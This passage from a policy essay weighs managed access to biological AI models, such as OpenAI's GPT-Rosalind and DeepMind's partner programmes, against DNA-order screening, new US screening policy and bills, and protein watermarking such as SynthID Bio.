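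The vetting allows OpenAI to relax the model's other safeguards. The company trained version 5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls trusted access "the primary safeguard". The model should still refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. But OpenAI does not block risky answers while the model is writing them, as it does with its more widely available models. Instead, it uses automated classifiers and other information to look for signs of misuse, has specialists review some cases, and can restrict or end an organization's access.

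For many biologists, having fewer requests blocked may matter more than the model's extra training. On OpenAI's test of practical laboratory problems, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2%, a useful but modest improvement over the ordinary GPT-5.5's 55.8%. Wintermute and colleagues found that the ordinary model's filters block a lot of routine biology, and a scientist who passes the vetting should have much less of her work blocked.

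OpenAI has a separate programme for biologists who want fewer obstacles when they use its ordinary models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a biologist's organization to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a successful claim over use that broke the terms. Government bodies that can't legally agree to cover these costs are exempt from that clause. A large drug company can accept the clause easily, but a university's lawyers might take months to review it.

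Academic access is improving, though not everywhere. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced free access for eligible laboratories. Only laboratories at US universities can apply, and the plan doesn't include the programming interface. Each approval covers one laboratory, so others at the same university have to apply separately. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of the interface for defensive projects such as disease surveillance. A university in Lagos that wants the model for ordinary research would still need a business agreement with OpenAI.

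### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind is less specific about its terms. In July 2026 it announced a joint programme with Isomorphic Labs to help prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) says the two companies had advanced more than 15 partnerships with governments, biosecurity organizations and researchers in the previous year. DeepMind gives trusted researchers its latest AI systems for work on vaccines and other countermeasures. Isomorphic does not share its drug-design engine but has set up a team to run it for governments and nonprofits during an outbreak, much as the epidemic modellers do for federal agencies.

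The announcement doesn't explain how DeepMind decides whom to trust, so a scientist who isn't already in touch with the company can't tell whether she would qualify. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* reports that DeepMind's safety framework treats this kind of access as a "low-risk" restricted release, not a public deployment. That is reasonable as long as the group of partners stays small and the vetting is good, but outsiders can't judge the vetting.

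A host has to protect accounts as well as approve them, because vetting partners doesn't help if someone else can get in. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a short list of vetted partners because of its hacking abilities, but NTI noted that reports of unauthorized access appeared within days of the announcement in April 2026.

Two months later, legitimate users lost access too when Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models after a US export control order, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept access to the preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost it.

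If a vaccine laboratory in Brazil relies on a protein model hosted in California, a US government order could stop its work overnight, even if the host had carefully vetted the laboratory. International research groups might therefore want hosts in more than one country before they give up open models.

### Who could run it for university models?

OpenAI can pay for vetting out of what it charges customers. A university group that gives its model away has no such income, and the work could be considerable. Suppose that only 5,000 separate people were behind Evo 2's many downloads from Hugging Face, and that checking each one took ten minutes:

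5,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 830 hours

Even the lightest kind of check would take one person about five months of full-time work. Software could do most of it, but a person would still have to review the unclear cases, which often involve scientists from small or unfamiliar institutions. Adding a half-hour video call for everyone would take another 2,500 hours, more than a year's work.

Several kinds of organization could take this on instead:

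| Who runs the system | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory that built the model | Knows the model best | Staff leave and grants end |
| A US national laboratory | Already has computers, lawyers and vetting staff | Foreign scientists may not trust it or be able to use it |
| A research funder | Already knows many of the scientists and can pay | Legal liability and different rules in each country |
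| A commercial platform | Already has an easy interface and paying customers | Charges may exclude poorer users, and biosecurity is not its purpose |
| A nonprofit such as IBBIS | Specializes in biosecurity | Needs steady outside funding |

Research funders look like the best choice to pay for hosting the riskier models. They already pay for the research and could include several years of hosting in the grant. Carter and Butchello want them to offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow suitable access rules, which would make managed access a benefit to developers instead of a burden. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has already committed to a shared platform for its own AI tools.

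The cost would be manageable if the strict checks covered only a few models. Carter and Butchello expect levels 3 and 4 to contain fewer tools than the lower levels. Level 2 might need only a registration page, which developers can already set up on Hugging Face. Laboratories would have more reason to cooperate if promotion committees gave them credit for a managed release.

A shared platform would also need a plan for closing. Users lose access to a hosted model when the money runs out, unless the host has agreed to pass it to someone else, whereas published weights can be used long after the grant ends. By the time the platform closes, the model may be old enough for its weights to be published.

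### Does checking users reduce misuse?

Nobody has shown that managed access works. Carter and Butchello based their scheme on interviews and have no data on outcomes. Feldman and colleagues rely on a comparison with banking, where billions of payments still go through despite the checks. That shows the checks are bearable, but not how much crime they prevent or whether they would work as well for biology. Banks can learn from many attempts at fraud, but attempts to misuse a protein model are probably very rare.

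Some anecdotal evidence suggests that a gatekeeper can help. After Sean Ekins warned about drug-discovery AI, he received malicious requests and turned them down. This suggests that some people with bad intentions ask openly, and that a person who reads their requests can refuse them. If Ekins had posted his model online, they wouldn't have needed to ask him.

Identity checks may work less well for scientific models than for chat models. Many of the novices who might misuse a chat model would fail even a simple check for a connection to biology. The experts Sandbrink worried about would probably have a university email address, a list of publications and a plausible project. Feldman and colleagues concede that their scheme would struggle to stop a careful insider, or a government that set up a fake institute. For these users, verification mostly helps the host know whom to investigate if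 something goes wrong, which may deter some of them, especially those with a career to lose.

Hosts could collect better evidence fairly cheaply. They could hire testers to apply under invented identities and count how many get through, as companies do when they test their own security. They could also publish how many real applicants they reject, from which countries, and how many of those succeed on appeal. OpenAI is in a good position to start, because it now vets organizations around the world and can compare what they do with what they said they would. These figures would show whether the checks admit and reject the right people, though not how many attacks the checks had prevented.

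## Can screening DNA orders make open release safe?

Screening DNA orders makes open release safer, but it can't yet justify publishing every model. Many protein designers would rather put checks on DNA orders than on models. A design is harmless until someone makes it, and a laboratory usually orders the DNA for it from a company. These designers argue that scientists can share their models freely if the company checks the order. Signatories of the 2024 protein designers' statement promised to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders.

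Screening DNA orders has advantages over restricting models. Restricting a new model doesn't affect the ones people have already downloaded, whereas a DNA maker can check designs from all of them, and from people who don't use AI. The DNA maker also knows who is paying and where the parcel is going, which the developer of an open model doesn't. Screening also probably involves fewer organizations. The industry's main screening group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, had 40 members from 10 countries in 2025, according to Diggans (2025) in *Protecting DNA Data Storage*. The consortium doesn't include every DNA maker, but Epoch AI's survey includes almost 1,200 models.

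### What a DNA maker checks

Screening covers both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins. A match can be legitimate, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need such sequences and harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. A specialist at the company therefore reviews the match and may ask the customer about it.

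The company checks the customer by confirming the person's identity and looking for a connection to an organization with a plausible use for the DNA. Suppose a hospital researcher orders part of a viral gene for a diagnostic test. The software flags the order, and the company ships the DNA after confirming that she works in a virology laboratory. If someone placed the same order but gave no institution and wouldn't explain the purpose, the company could refuse the order and alert the authorities.

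Many DNA companies, especially the largest, already screen both customers and orders, according to NTI's *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture*. NTI describes the current response to sequences that resemble nothing in nature as a patchwork of case-by-case decisions. Customer checks matter more for these orders, because a company can find out who the customer is even when it can't tell what the sequence does.

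A Microsoft-led study in *Science* in October 2025 found that screening software missed some AI-redesigned sequences and that updates improved detection (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*). Screening software will need more updates as design models improve, and the people who maintain it need to know what new models can do. A developer could help by giving them access to a model a few months before publishing it.

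### The new American policy

The US health department issued its first comprehensive guidance for screening gene orders in 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded organizations to buy only from companies that followed screening standards. A May 2025 executive order called for a revised version of that policy, with enforcement, as AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* recounts. Until then, the government had largely relied on companies to attest to their own compliance.

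The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements:

- Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers, report orders of concern and keep records for at least eight years. They must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, has verified.
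- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorized, apart from limited offline use.

NIST will write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers by posing as an attacker. A grant holder who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university, so universities have a strong reason to monitor what their laboratories buy.

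This is a big improvement on self-certification, but the policy won't be in full force until October 2027, and it covers only people who take federal money. That includes much of academic biology, but probably not someone planning an attack. The policy would hinder an attacker mainly if suppliers chose to screen all their customers the same way. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, says Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes they will. But NTI points out that nothing requires them to, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

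Other specialists quoted by 王 noted further gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said the policy applies to new benchtop machines but not to the many already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the old ones but doesn't require it. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". A later president could also rewrite the policy.

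### The push for a law

Congress would have to act to bring every supplier and private customer under the same rules. On 3 June 2026, life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published an open letter asking Congress to mandate screening of orders for synthetic DNA and of the equipment needed to make it (GEN's *Open Letter* (2026)). The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

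*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* describes its signatories as having "a wide range of views" on AI policy. That is plausible, because both a scientist who opposes any restriction on models and someone who wants much stricter controls can support screening. Screening is also convenient for AI companies, since DNA makers would do most of the work. The signatures therefore show broad support for screening, but not agreement that it is enough. NTI also supports mandatory screening, but as one of several layers of defence, including managed access.

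Republican Tom Cotton introduced the main Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require DNA makers to screen both orders and customers (National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026)). A bipartisan House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026)). Neither had become law by early December.

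The House did pass a milder bill, H.R. 3029, in July. It would direct NIST to carry out research and bring government and industry together to write voluntary standards (House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*). The bill wouldn't require anyone to screen orders, but good standards would make a later mandate easier to write.

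A mandate is unlikely this year. In September, members of a House biotechnology caucus said they wouldn't push new legislation before the end of the year, according to Legis1, a legislative news service. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants Congress to merge the two screening bills and pass the result early in the next session, with binding rules due within a year. Even on that timetable, the rules might not arrive until 2028. Major American DNA makers support a law covering the whole market, partly because companies that screen now have to compete with ones that save money by not screening.

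### Rules in other countries

Britain published guidance on screening DNA orders in 2024. *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* (Peresson, 2025) lists it alongside the European Union's planned Biotech Act, New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill and an international gene synthesis standard with a section on biosecurity. In 2025, the EU was considering screening requirements for its act, according to Diggans. Guidance and bills don't legally bind DNA makers, and Peresson notes that use of the international standards varies.

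Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty. If foreign companies must screen in order to sell to American customers, many might apply the same checks to everyone, since running two systems costs money. This is more promising than waiting for every government to agree, but it gives companies that don't sell to the United States no reason to screen.

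These differences matter a lot for open release because weights posted on Hugging Face are available almost everywhere at once, including in countries with no screening rules. Good screening in Boston doesn't protect people there from a dangerous virus made with DNA ordered in a country without screening, because the virus could spread across borders.

### Giving DNA makers more information

Screening would work better if DNA makers knew more about unfamiliar designs. Researchers and companies are working on several ways to tell them:

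| Proposal | What the DNA maker would learn | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Function-based screening | What a sequence might do, even if it is unlike known threats | Proposed, with research under way |
| Design records | Where a design came from | A standard is in development |
| Watermarks | Whether a participating model produced the design | A tested prototype, with published code |

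Function-based screening is the most direct response to AI-designed sequences. Critics of S. 3741 worry that it relies too heavily on matching orders to known sequences, and NTI reports that current proposals recommend exploring checks on function instead. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends sorting orders into tiers by what the sequence does. A company could then ship an ordinary enzyme immediately and spend its time reviewing sequences with a worrying predicted function. CSIS expects this to improve security and reduce the industry's workload.

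The savings depend on accurate predictions. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a month and its software wrongly flags 1% of them. Reviewing those 1,000 harmless orders at half an hour each would take 500 hours, or about three people's full-time work. Proteins with similar functions can also be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so the company would still need to check customers as well.

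Open models could make function-based screening easier to build. Software that predicts what a protein does is a scientific model, and a small screening company can adapt a published one instead of training its own. Restricting too many models could therefore weaken the safeguard that protein designers want to rely on.

A DNA maker could use a design record to see which tool produced a sequence and perhaps who used it. NTI and the software company Lattice Automation are developing a Biodesign Metadata Security Standard for this purpose. A record could carry a digital signature, which would let the recipient check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the design is safe.

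This works best for hosted models, because the host knows which account made a design and could sign the record automatically. When a scientist runs an open model on her own computer, nobody else sees what happened, so her university would have to vouch for the record. Many legitimate designs will also arrive without a record, at least for years, and a company that refused them all would lose most of its customers.

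### DeepMind's watermark

In July 2026, Google DeepMind was still adapting SynthID, its watermark for AI-generated content, to biology. On 30 September, Kohli, Stutz and colleagues (2026) announced working methods in *SynthID Bio*. For a protein sequence, an algorithm adjusts the choice of certain amino acids so that they form a hidden pattern. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, a DNA maker with the right key could detect the pattern and check that it fits what the customer has said about the design.

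The main worry was that marking a protein, which changes some of its amino acids, would spoil it. DeepMind made marked and unmarked versions of proteins designed to bind to three targets and tested them in the lab. The marked versions bound as often and as strongly as the unmarked ones, according to *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* (Pogorelec, 2026). DeepMind also built a version of AlphaFold 3 that marks the structures it predicts. With Hie's team, it has marked a bacteriophage genome designed with Evo 2, and in early tests the phages still worked. These are good results, but tests on three targets can't show that a mark is harmless in every kind of protein.

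University researchers are working on similar methods. *Securing the Language of Life* presents one watermark that changes a DNA sequence without impairing the protein it encodes, and another that passes from the DNA to the protein.

A watermark can reassure a DNA maker, but its absence means very little because natural sequences and designs from many tools don't have one. NTI therefore suggests putting SynthID Bio in models known to have other safeguards, so that a watermark would be a sign that a design is likely to be safe. DNA makers would still have to screen unmarked orders in the usual way. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA maker, gave DeepMind early feedback and called the method "a promising new addition to the biosecurity toolbox", according to Pogorelec.

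This plan suits open models poorly because anyone who runs one can change the published code and weights, including any code that adds a mark. Outside experts warned in Live Science's *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation* that AI can also strip marks from finished designs. DeepMind acknowledges that it still has to make the marks resistant to deliberate tampering.

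Even a watermark that nobody could remove would give a DNA maker less reason for confidence in a design from an open model than in one from a well-run hosted service. It would show which model someone had used, but no host would have checked the user or monitored the requests. If the added confidence in hosted services led to faster delivery, scientists would have a practical reason to choose the hosted version. Watermarks may therefore do more to encourage managed access than to make open release safe.

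The marks could also be useful in open science. Databases such as the Protein Data Bank and GenBank accept outside submissions, and the marks could help curators label artificial entries. The labels would help developers who train models on these databases and want to know which sequences came from nature.

### Does screening replace release decisions?

The strongest supporters of screening don't think it is enough on its own. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030, more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines will screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers will recognize worrying sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants legitimate customers to still get their DNA cheaply and easily.

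Those are ambitious goals, but up to a fifth of companies could still skip the checks in 2030. Monrad and colleagues also say that many current screening methods may need further work because of recent technical advances, including more capable AI agents. They are optimistic about the improvements under way but would put less effort into screening if it became less reliable. One of them, Tessa Alexanian, spent years building a free screening tool and promoting it around the world, so she has little reason to undersell screening.

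They want some uncertainty to remain about which companies might let a dangerous order through. This is sensible, but it makes the argument for open release harder to check. A university group can't easily find out how complete screening is before relying on it, and a published list of weaknesses would help people evade screening. NIST could test suppliers confidentially and publish only an overall result.

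DNA screening doesn't prevent misuse of most chemistry models, because a chemist can make a small molecule without ordering any DNA. Controls on listed chemicals offer some protection, but developers of chemistry models can't defend open release by pointing to DNA screening, as protein designers do.

Screening matters most when deciding whether to release biological models of moderate risk. A model that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease could be open even if nobody screened DNA orders. For a protein-design tool whose worst plausible misuse would be local, reliable screening might be the best reason to publish the weights. It is a much weaker reason for a model that could substantially help someone make a pandemic virus, since a single missed order could be disastrous. Gronvall told *Science* that screening is necessary but only one of many measures, according to 王. She also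 wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

Screening complements release decisions and can sometimes change them, but it doesn't replace them. A group that publishes a risky model in December 2026 is relying on American rules that won't take full effect until October 2027, and on foreign rules that may come later or never. The group could instead host the model until screening has proved reliable, then publish the weights.
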